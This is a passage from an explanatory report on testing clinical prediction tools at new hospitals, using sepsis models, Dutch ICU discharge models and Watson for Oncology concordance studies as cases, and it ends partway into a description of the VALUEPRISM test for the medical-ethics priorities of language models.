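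Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should have the outcome. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend plotting predicted against observed risk over the whole range, because averages can hide errors. In their example, a model of death after a heart attack predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths overall but overestimated risks above 20%. The model could still be useful because it was accurate between 5% and 10%, where doctors were more likely to change a decision. That range also matters most to Hospitals A and B.

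Two further measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Lowering the threshold usually raises sensitivity and lowers positive predictive value, because the model catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so it cannot show that two hospitals use different thresholds. Suppose a model gives every patient's risk correctly, and hospital B's consultants keep exactly those patients whose risk is 10% or more. Every patient they keep then has a higher score than every patient they discharge, so the AUROC for predicting their decisions is a perfect 1. But if the model advises keeping patients from 5% upwards, it disagrees with the consultants about every patient between 5% and 10%.

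Calibration also means something different for a model trained on judgments, because an output of 70% may mean that 70% of A's consultants would keep the patient, whatever the patient's actual risk. B should check whether its own consultants keep about 70% of such patients. If they keep 40%, their norms or their risk estimates differ from those at A, or the records leave out something that matters.

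### A discharge model at three Dutch hospitals

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the invented case. Using data on 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals, they trained a separate model at each hospital to predict death or readmission within seven days of leaving intensive care, then tested each model at the other two.

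The models still ranked patients fairly well at other hospitals. Each hospital's own model had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77, and models from other hospitals scored between almost zero and 0.07 lower. Calibration was less reliable, especially for heart surgery patients. At Amsterdam University Medical Center, 2.2% of these patients died or returned. The local model predicted 3.2% on average, but the model from OLVG, a large teaching hospital, predicted 8.5%, and the model from Maasstad Ziekenhuis, which performs no heart surgery, predicted 6.0%.

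If doctors in Amsterdam had kept every patient with a predicted risk of 5% or more, OLVG's model would have led them to keep many heart patients whose actual risk was far lower. The doctors might have thought the model was based on a stricter norm, when it had only overestimated the risk.

Recalibration, which adjusts predictions to match local frequencies, can correct such errors, but one correction for the whole hospital would not be enough here. OLVG's model predicted that 10.0% of all Amsterdam patients would die or return, but only 5.9% did. Scaling every prediction down by the same factor would give 5.0% for heart patients, which is still too high, and 6.7% for the others, which is too low because the actual figure was 9.2%. B should therefore check calibration within each large group of patients.

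### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the electronic record system sold by Epic Systems. Version 1, released in 2018, did poorly in several independent tests. In one study, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that at two Houston emergency departments it caught 14.7% of cases within six hours of an alert, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

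Version 2 of the sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model before using it. The test covered 227,091 encounters (visits or hospital stays), of which 7,401 involved sepsis. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at each one that would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

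| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

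Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but a threshold that suits one site could be badly wrong at another. A patient with a score of 20 would be above Michigan's threshold and well below Emory's. The scores are not probabilities of sepsis, and tuning had not put them on a common scale.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. The model ranked patients best and raised the fewest false alarms at MetroHealth, but its flags were less likely to be right there than in Oregon because sepsis was much less common. Out of 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, the model would correctly flag about 11 of 18 sepsis cases and wrongly flag about 39 other patients. In Oregon, it would correctly flag 38 of 64 and wrongly flag about 112.

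Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model probably detects infections that began outside hospital more easily than those that began inside, and the Michigan and Oregon centres treat more complicated patients. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts would therefore get less use from the model than the study's results suggest.

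How predictions are counted affects a model's measured performance as much as the site does. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently, without tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalisation once, but 0.62 when they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By the hourly method, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

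For patients who develop sepsis, the first method takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alarms. The second method is closer to what doctors experience. B has the same choice, since a patient its consultants review on six mornings would receive six pieces of advice. If the consultants will act on the advice each morning, B should judge each morning's advice.

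The untuned figure of 0.86 falls within the range that Wong and colleagues found with tuning, and they had no untuned results from their own sites for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much tuning improved the ranking.

### Local practice inside a factual label

Hospitals rarely record sepsis directly. Wong and colleagues identified it using Sepsis-3, a standard definition that requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. They inferred that doctors suspected an infection if they had ordered a culture of a body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whose doctors did not order both would count as not having it.

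Suppose two hospitals see identical patients. At one, doctors order cultures and antibiotics at the first sign of trouble, while at the other they prefer to wait. The model flags a patient with a mild infection and slightly worse kidney function who recovers within a day. The flag counts as correct at the first hospital, where the patient has already had cultures and antibiotics, but as a false alarm at the second. The difference in measured accuracy comes entirely from how readily doctors treat, which is partly a norm.

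Alerts can also change the label, because an alert may prompt a doctor to place the orders that make it count as correct. Clinicians at the four health systems saw the alerts, but Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels and version 1 had already been sending alerts.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and compared the same scores with three definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance. The share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%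 across the definitions. If two hospitals report different accuracy, B should check whether they used the same definition.

### Why models fail at new sites

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, divide the causes of failure into experimental sources, which the people building and testing a model can control, and inherent sources, which come from how hospitals produce their data. They list four experimental sources:

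- **Overfitting:** the model relies on patterns that appeared in the training data by chance.
- **Information leaks:** the training data contain clues that would be missing in real use. If records of patients without sepsis run until discharge but other records stop when sepsis begins, signs that a patient is about to go home give away the answer.
- **Different definitions:** the new site uses the same name for a different thing, or different codes for the same laboratory test.
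- **The wrong question:** the model answers one question and its users ask another.

A 1997 model that predicted deaths from pneumonia is an example of answering the wrong question. The researchers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, but their data showed how likely patients were to survive with usual hospital care. They openly assumed that low-risk patients would have similar chances in both places. In 2015, other researchers found that this assumption failed for people with asthma. These patients survived more often than others with pneumonia because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, and they would have been in much greater danger at home.

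The 2015 researchers changed the model's weight for asthma by hand, and later writers cited the case as a machine learning error. Lasko and colleagues disagree, arguing that the model had correctly learned how patients fared with hospital care, but not how they would fare without it. Changing the weight for asthma would not help other patients whose survival also depended on extra care.

Hospital B would make the same mistake if it treated a prediction of what A's consultants would decide as advice on what its own consultants should do.

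Inherent differences between sites remain even if the builders make no mistakes. A cause of disease, such as smoking, may be more common at one site than another. Sites also differ in which tests doctors order, when they order them and how they record the results. A powerful model can learn from these habits. In the Dutch study, the most important input to the Amsterdam model was whether anyone had measured a particular heart enzyme, whatever the result. That input would be misleading at a hospital that ordered the test for different patients.

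Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital details, such as the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

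Lasko and colleagues warn that removing all traces of local habits could make models much less accurate. They point out that radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained models on intensive care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend patients, for whom doctors ordered tests in a different pattern. A model that took account of the testing pattern was more robust to the change than models that ignored the pattern. However, the change from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is probably smaller than the change from one hospital to another.

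Lasko and colleagues suspect that inherent sources cause many failures, but they know of no experiment that has measured how often each kind of source causes them.

### Whether anyone can validate a model for good

Hospital A might tell B that the model has already passed tests elsewhere. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people can mistake the word "validated" for a sign of approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

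For example, one model predicted deaths from COVID-19 in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries and estimated that its AUROC at a new site would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87. They also estimated that the number of deaths there could range from about a quarter of the number predicted to almost twice that number.

Time can have similar effects. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk did not steadily decline over those years, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC, which measures that ranking, would have missed the growing overestimate.

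Evidence from many sites is still useful. Riley and colleagues also say that no model is ever completely validated, but add that each good result in a different setting makes success in an untested one more likely. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020), for example, reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89 for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, with similar results on new patients and at several sites. Van Calster and colleagues reply that even good results in tens of places would not guarantee success in the next one.

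No amount of evidence guarantees future results in any field, so B needs to know how much results usually vary. Results for sepsis models vary a great deal. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.91, but estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. Several of the studies used the same public databases, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

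A model trained on varied data still needs a local test. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that combined models from several healthcare databases and tested them on a database it had left out. Ranking improved, but calibration was still poor. Results from many sites can therefore help B decide whether a model is worth a silent trial, but B still has to check calibration and the threshold on its own patients.

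B will also have to repeat the test as its patients and practices change. *From bedside to bench* notes that testing a model already in use brings its own difficulties. If doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. Consultants who have seen the model's advice can no longer provide an independent comparison. B could reduce this second problem by asking them to record a decision on some patients before seeing its advice.

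### What these tests show about values

Most of these studies tested predictions of outcomes. If a model's predicted risks match what happens at B, then B can trust them, but it still has to decide how much risk to accept. Wong and colleagues used 60% sensitivity to make the four health systems comparable, but their results don't show that missing 40% of sepsis cases is acceptable.

Riley and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a threshold, or a range of thresholds, with clinicians and patients before they analyse the results. They can then calculate the net benefit, which weighs the good that a model does against the harm:

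net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / n

Here t is the threshold and n is the number of patients. For a discharge model, a true positive is a patient whom the model would keep and who would have done badly on the ward. A false positive is a patient whom it would keep needlessly. Preventing one bad discharge is worth 19 needless stays at A's threshold of 5%, and nine at B's threshold of 10%.

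Suppose a well-calibrated model estimates the risk for 1,000 patients. It gives 100 of them a risk of 10% or more, and 25 of these would do badly if discharged. It gives another 150 a risk between 5% and 10%, and 10 of these would do badly.

| Per 1,000 patients | Keep from 5% | Keep from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad discharges prevented | 35 | 25 |
| Needless stays | 215 | 75 |
| Net benefit by A's values | 23.7 | 21.1 |
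| Net benefit by B's values | 11.1 | 16.7 |

The lower threshold is better by A's values and worse by B's, although the patients, predictions and outcomes are the same. A validation study could establish the first two rows, given enough information about what would happen to patients who stay, but somebody would still have to choose between the last two.

Hospitals compared the advice of Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment adviser, with local experts' decisions. This kind of comparison does bring values into the test, but the experts' decisions also reflect their beliefs and mistakes.

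## Working out why the model and local experts disagree: Watson for Oncology

Suppose Hospital B's silent trial finds that its consultants would reject the model's advice for one patient in five. B may need to correct the model's risk estimates, change the threshold or find more beds, and the overall rejection rate doesn't show which. To choose, B first has to find out why its consultants and the model disagree. Hospitals in Asia faced the same problem with Watson for Oncology ("Watson" below).

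### How Watson ranked treatments

IBM built Watson with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) reports that the training took more than four years. The training combined American treatment experience with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of American cancer centres.

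*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg et al., 2019) describes how Watson was trained for breast cancer. Watson produced treatment options for more than 550 test cases, Sloan Kettering's experts scored them, and IBM used the scores to improve the program. Watson also searched medical journals and textbooks for supporting evidence. But its recommendations came from training by Sloan Kettering doctors, not from the literature, according to a news report quoted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*.

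When a doctor entered a patient's details, Watson sorted the possible treatments into three groups. "Recommended" treatments were the ones Sloan Kettering preferred, "for consideration" treatments were alternatives with some evidence behind them, and "not recommended" treatments had a specific reason or strong evidence against them. The scoring method was confidential, as Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) note in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, so a hospital could not check why one treatment ranked above another.

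The "recommended" group therefore reflected one hospital's preferences. McNamara and colleagues compared Watson's advice with the choices of three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey. The specialist who had worked at Sloan Kettering chose a "recommended" treatment 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two, though this difference could be due to chance.

Watson reached China in March 2017 and soon served more than 70 medical institutions there, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The Register (2019) reported that Watson had given incorrect and unsafe recommendations during testing, and that IBM's health division had laid off staff after failing to win hospital contracts. IBM sold the division at the start of 2022, according to *IBM kills Watson IoT Platform*.

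### Agreement with local doctors

Most studies of Watson measured concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the treatment that local doctors chose. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 of these studies and reports concordance from 23.2% to 95.83%. Both extremes come from small groups: 95 Korean patients with breast cancer (23.2%) and 24 Chinese patients with ovarian cancer (95.83%). The review also lists concordance of 11.9% for 42 Chinese patients with gastric (stomach) cancer, which its stated range omits.

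Four more studies are useful here because they looked into the reasons for disagreement:

- Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied advanced gastric cancer at the same Korean hospital as Kim and colleagues.
- Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied gastric cancer in Qingdao, China.
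- Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, studied advanced lung cancer in Beijing.
- Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, studied four cancers in Bangkok.

The table combines their results with others from Wu and colleagues' review.

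| Country and cancer | Source | Patients | Matched "recommended" | Matched either group | Reasons or patterns reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | Wu and colleagues | 638 | 62% | 93% | Much less agreement from age 65 |
| Thailand, four cancers | Suwanvecho and colleagues | 313 pairs of treatments | 53% | Not measured | Side effects in older patients, cost, outdated advice |
| South Korea, colorectal | Kim and colleagues | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% | Watson's preference for older drugs, its caution above age 70, an uninsured drug |
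| South Korea, colorectal | Wu and colleagues | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% | Newer drugs that insurance had begun to cover |
| South Korea, advanced gastric | Choi and colleagues | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% | Different standard chemotherapy, insurance, medical history, clinical trials |
| China, gastric | Tian and colleagues | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% | A common Chinese drug combination missing from Watson, different use of surgery and radiotherapy |
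| China, lung | Liu and colleagues | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% | Radiotherapy after chemotherapy instead of alongside it, Chinese drugs |
| China, advanced lung | Yao and colleagues | 165 | 3.0% | 73.3% | Chinese drugs, American drugs not yet approved in China, gentler treatment around age 80 |
| China, breast | Wu and colleagues | 1,977 | Not given | 56% | Doctors' own judgement (48% of disagreements), Watson's departures from NCCN guidelines (33%), treatments missing from China (11%) or from Watson (8%) |

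Country alone does not explain these differences. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai, while another Chinese study in Wu and colleagues' review found 66.9% for 175 patients with the same cancer.

### Facts, constraints and norms

To decide how to handle a disagreement, a hospital needs to know whether it is about a fact, a constraint or a norm. Evidence can settle a disagreement about a fact, such as how well a drug works. A constraint limits what the hospital can do, whatever its doctors prefer. Two sides that disagree about a norm may choose differently even if they accept the same facts and have the same resources.

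| Reason for disagreement | Example | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug is unavailable or nobody will pay for it | Korean insurance did not cover regorafenib, which Watson and the local team both recommended | Constraint | Remove options the site cannot offer, and restore them when this changes |
| The national guideline differs | Chinese doctors use a drug combination that Watson did not list | Norm, based partly on facts about the drugs | Add the local guideline |
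| The patients differ | A gene mutation that affects lung cancer treatment is about three times as common in China as in the West | Fact | Test and adjust the model on local patients |
| Doctors treat old people differently | Doctors in Beijing gave some patients of about 80 one drug where Watson recommended two | Norm, mixed with facts about side effects | Measure the side effects, then ask the site how much risk is acceptable |
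| The advice is outdated | Watson continued to put older drugs first for Korean patients with colorectal cancer | Fact | Update the model |
| One side has made an error | Watson's advice took no account of a patient's tuberculosis | Fact | Correct it and look for similar cases |

Local constraints can explain a large share of disagreements. In one Chinese study that Wu and colleagues review, Watson's advice matched the doctors' choices for only 27.5% of 102 patients with metastatic breast cancer. About 40% of the disagreements arose because China had not yet approved a class of drugs that Watson recommended. Suwanvecho and colleagues counted only treatments available in Thailand, so the disagreements they found must have had other causes, although cost was still one of them.

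Constraints can also produce agreement. Among Korean patients with metastatic colorectal cancer, Watson matched the doctors 64.2% of the time before the national insurance covered a newer type of drug, and 20.3% afterwards. The doctors switched to the newer drugs once patients could afford them, but Watson still put the older ones first. A hospital that had tested Watson before the change might have concluded that it shared the doctors' norms.

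A treatment missing from the model's list can make hospitals seem to differ more than they do. Tian and colleagues found that the patient had received SOX, a combination of S-1 and oxaliplatin, in 55 of 107 disagreements about gastric cancer. Chinese doctors use SOX partly because they follow Japanese guidelines. If Watson had accepted it as an alternative to a similar combination on its list, agreement would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%.

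Watson's advice for older patients was sometimes more cautious than local doctors' practice and sometimes more aggressive. Kim and colleagues report that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because the drug can damage nerves, while Korean doctors were more willing to use it. McNamara and colleagues report that specialists in New Jersey found Watson's options for older women more aggressive than their hospital preferred. A hospital therefore cannot correct for age by making all of Watson's advice more or less cautious, and must look at each cancer and treatment separately.

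The age examples also combine facts with values. The Thai panel rejected one of Watson's drug combinations as too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer. That judgement depends on both how often the drugs cause harm at that age and how much harm the panel would accept.

Some of Watson's errors could have been dangerous. Liu and colleagues describe a patient with lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The standard treatment Watson recommended might have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Zhou and colleagues mention a patient with colon cancer for whom Watson ruled out a treatment because of one poor kidney test. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the treatment.

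Missing information can look like an error of judgement. The study behind the 23.2% figure compared Watson's advice with and without the results of a gene test. Without the results, Watson was right for 92% of patients on one side of the treatment decision but only 21% on the other. With them, it was right for 100% and 80%. The remedy was to give Watson the test results, and changing its values would not have helped.

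### Checking the stated reason

Doctors' explanations for a disagreement may be wrong. Liu and colleagues say 34 of the 51 disagreements they found arose because Chinese doctors usually give radiotherapy after chemotherapy, while Watson recommended both at once. They say doctors do this because Chinese patients are often physically weaker than Western patients and cannot tolerate the combination. Tian and colleagues also found that Chinese doctors used less radiotherapy than Watson advised, but they blame limited equipment and cost as well as side effects.

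The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If patients cannot tolerate the combined treatment, a hospital should keep avoiding it even after buying better equipment, but if equipment is the obstacle, the hospital should adopt Watson's advice once it has the machines. Neither study tested its explanation, for instance by comparing side effects in similar patients who received the two treatments together and separately.

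The way researchers classify the reasons for disagreement can also hide a financial constraint. Choi and colleagues list 38 disagreements and attribute only three to patients who refused a drug for financial reasons. They classify another 11 as a different choice of chemotherapy for metastatic tumours with a protein called HER2, but explain elsewhere that Korean insurance did not cover the combinations Watson recommended for such patients. If that was the reason in all 11 cases, financial constraints explain 14 of the 38 disagreements. However, the figure of 11 is doubtful because the study included only nine patients with HER2-positive tumours.

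Hospital B could get better evidence by asking its consultants about each disagreement. Suppose the model advises keeping a patient with a 7% risk, and the consultant would discharge them. B can first ask whether the consultant would keep the patient if there were plenty of beds. If so, the disagreement comes from a constraint. If the consultant would still discharge the patient, showing the consultant a reliable risk score can help B tell whether the disagreement is about the facts or reflects a different norm.

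People can be wrong about what they would do, so B should compare the answers with its records. If consultants say they discharge patients at 7% only because beds are short, the records should show that they keep more of these patients on quiet days. If they don't, the 10% threshold may have become a habit or a norm that would survive the shortage. Those who decide whose norms should govern should also decide whether B should treat a practice that began as a response to scarcity as its own norm.

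B should also hide which treatment came from the model when it asks who was right. Suwanvecho and colleagues did this with a panel of experienced oncologists from the same hospital. Watson's recommendation was identical to the hospital's treatment in 166 of 313 pairs. The panel judged the other 147:

| Panel's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's treatment acceptable | 47 |
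| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson's option was therefore unacceptable in 75 pairs and the hospital's in 47. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices. This standard favoured the hospital, but 15% of the hospital's treatments did not meet it. In one case, the panel thought that a 70-year-old with lung cancer should have received chemotherapy, as Watson recommended, instead of radiotherapy to relieve symptoms. Changing Watson to match the hospital's decisions in such cases would have made it repeat the hospital's mistakes.

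### Problems with concordance as a measure

Concordance depends heavily on what counts as a match. In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis of nine studies with 2,463 patients, concordance was 81.5% when "for consideration" counted as agreement and 52.7% when it did not. These figures come from slightly different sets of studies. For the 1,738 patients with full data, the rates were 84.1% and 55.2%, so the broader definition adds about 29 percentage points.

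The higher figure shows how often Watson's advice allowed the local treatment, and the lower one shows how often the local doctors chose what Sloan Kettering preferred. A hospital that wants to know whether it shares Sloan Kettering's preferences needs the lower figure. In Kim and colleagues' study, the Korean team's choice followed the NCCN guidelines for 67 of 69 patients and Watson's first choice did so for 61, but the two matched for only 32. So for at least 27 patients, the two choices differed even though both followed the guidelines. The guidelines often allow several treatments, and doctors' preferences among them can depend on their values as well as their reading of the evidence.

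Studies also differ in what they compare Watson's recommendations with. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* that some studies use the recommendation of a team of specialists and others use the treatment the patient received. In the second kind of study, if a patient refused the team's recommendation, Watson's recommendation could match the team's and still be counted as wrong.

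Many studies leave out patients for whom Watson gave no advice. Liu and colleagues began with 182 patients, but Watson could not advise on 33. It matched the doctors for 98 of the other 149, which is 65.8% of those patients but only 54% of the original group. Zou, Tang and colleagues (2020) report 72.8% agreement for cervical cancer in *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Real Clinical Practice*, but this falls to 60% if all 300 patients are counted.

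Reviewing only the disagreements also inflates the agreement rate. Tian and colleagues cite a breast cancer study in which agreement rose from 77% to 93% after a second, blind review of the mismatched cases. Such a review can only raise the rate, because the doctors don't reconsider the cases where they had agreed with Watson. In Liu and colleagues' study, a similar review changed nothing.

Some agreement also happens by chance. Suppose a hospital uses five treatments equally often, and for each patient Watson recommends one of them and lists two others for consideration. A doctor who chose at random would match the recommended treatment 20% of the time and one of the three listed treatments 60% of the time, so counting "for consideration" as agreement would triple the chance rate. Kappa corrects for chance, and Kim and colleagues report a value of 0.255. But their counts show that this figure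 measures whether Watson and the team agreed about following the guidelines, not whether they chose the same treatment.

Adding local treatments to the model's list also raises concordance automatically. Liu and colleagues calculate that concordance would reach 93.2% if Watson accepted two Chinese drugs and separate radiotherapy. A few practices therefore explain most of the disagreements, but the higher figure does not show that the advice would be better, since a program that accepted every treatment the doctors chose would score 100% and give them no useful advice.

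McNamara and colleagues measured how much doctors' agreement with Watson rises when they can see its advice. They asked cancer doctors who did not specialise in breast cancer to choose treatments before and after seeing Watson's options. These doctors chose treatments that Watson labelled "recommended" or "for consideration" 75.5% of the time before and 95.3% after, while the rate for breast cancer specialists barely changed. The non-specialists may have learned something useful, or may have adopted Sloan Kettering's preferences without noticing.

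### Agreement and survival

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that concordance does not show whether patients benefit. Tian and colleagues tried to assess this by comparing survival in their 235 patients with gastric cancer. Average survival was 30.0 months when Watson's advice matched the treatment and 16.4 months when it did not. After adjusting for cancer stage and two other tumour features, they estimated that patients in the matching group died at 37% of the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

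The hospital's specialists chose every patient's treatment and the researchers consulted Watson afterwards, so the study does not show that following Watson saves lives. The two groups of patients may have had different chances of survival from the start. Among patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendations, 21% had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% in the other group. The most extensive spread to the lymph nodes was also less common among them, at 38% compared with 52%.

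Adjusting for stage removes some of this difference, but patients at the same stage can still differ in ways that affect both their treatment and their survival. If doctors departed from standard treatment mainly in unusually difficult cases, those patients would have died sooner whatever Watson advised. Among stage IV patients, the researchers found no significant difference in survival.

The reasons for disagreement also make it unlikely that the choice of treatment had a large effect. About half the patients in the non-matching group received SOX, which Tian and colleagues describe as a reasonable alternative to a combination that Watson listed. If the two work about equally well, switching these patients to Watson's choice would have made little difference to their survival.

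Wu and colleagues review two colorectal cancer studies that also found longer survival when Watson agreed with the doctors, and warn that disease stage may explain the result in one. A randomised trial could avoid this problem. When Watson and the specialists disagreed and both treatments were reasonable, researchers could assign one at random and compare how long patients lived and how severe their side effects were. If one treatment gave longer survival and the other milder side effects, doctors and patients would still have to decide which mattered more.

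## Testing which values a language model or reward model carries to a new setting

Watson's rankings came mainly from one cancer hospital, so doctors who disagreed with them knew whose preferences they reflected. If Hospital B were considering a general-purpose language model instead, that model would have learned from text by millions of people, ratings by its developer's labellers and rules the developer wrote. Hospital B would have no single source hospital whose consultants it could question, so it would have to infer the model's values from the decisions the model makes.

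Asking a model what it values would not be enough, because models can act against the values they state. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which language models did this, and one in which physicians did. They therefore built VALUEPRISM, a test that relies only on decisions.

### How VALUEPRISM works

The test has 50 medical dilemmas, each with two options that a reasonable doctor could recommend. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are disproportionate. The doctor must either continue intensive care or take the baby off the ventilator and provide comfort care.

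A language model drafted the cases based on real ones from the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence rather than values, or because the dilemma seemed contrived. Two physicians reviewed each of the remaining 50.

Each option has a tag for each of four principles of medical ethics:

- **Autonomy:** letting patients decide about their own care.
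- **Beneficence:** doing what will help the patient most.
- **Nonmaleficence:** not causing harm that a doctor could have predicted.
- **Justice:** sharing benefits, risks and resources fairly.

Each option has a tag for each principle, which is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tag from the first's gives a difference Δ between −2 and 2. Neither option is allowed to be better on every principle, so each choice involves a trade-off.

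The researchers record p, the share of times that a decision-maker picks the first option, and use logistic regression to find the weights w that best explain the choices:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each option's score broken down into four parts. The table shows how it works with three invented choices.

| First option, or second option | Difference in tags | First option picked | What this implies |
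|---|---|---|---|
| Let a patient leave intensive care early at their own request, or keep them for safety | Autonomy +2, nonmaleficence −2 | 6 times in 10 | 2w_A − 2w_N = ln(6/4) = 0.41 |
| Accept a patient's choice of a weaker treatment, or press for a stronger one | Autonomy +1, beneficence −1 | 5 times in 10 | w_A − w_B = ln(5/5) = 0 |
| Give the last bed to your own patient, or to a sicker stranger | Beneficence +1, justice −1 | 6 times in 10 | w_B − w_J = ln(6/4) = 0.41 |

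Autonomy and beneficence have equal weights here, nonmaleficence is 0.20 lower and justice is 0.41 lower. Chandak and colleagues turn such weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of v = e^(w_v / 0.262) / (sum of the same expression over all four principles)

They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. In the example, the four expressions are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.46 : 0.21, so autonomy and beneficence each get 37%, nonmaleficence gets 17% and justice gets 8%.

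The shares also depend on how consistent the decision-maker is. If the first patient had left nine times out of ten instead of six, autonomy's share would be 66 times that of nonmaleficence instead of about twice. A very consistent model can therefore seem to have more extreme priorities than a group of physicians who lean the same way but often disagree.

### Physicians disagree, but each model repeats itself

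Twenty-five US physicians answered all 50 cases once. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.244), and in 24 cases neither option received more than 70% of their votes.

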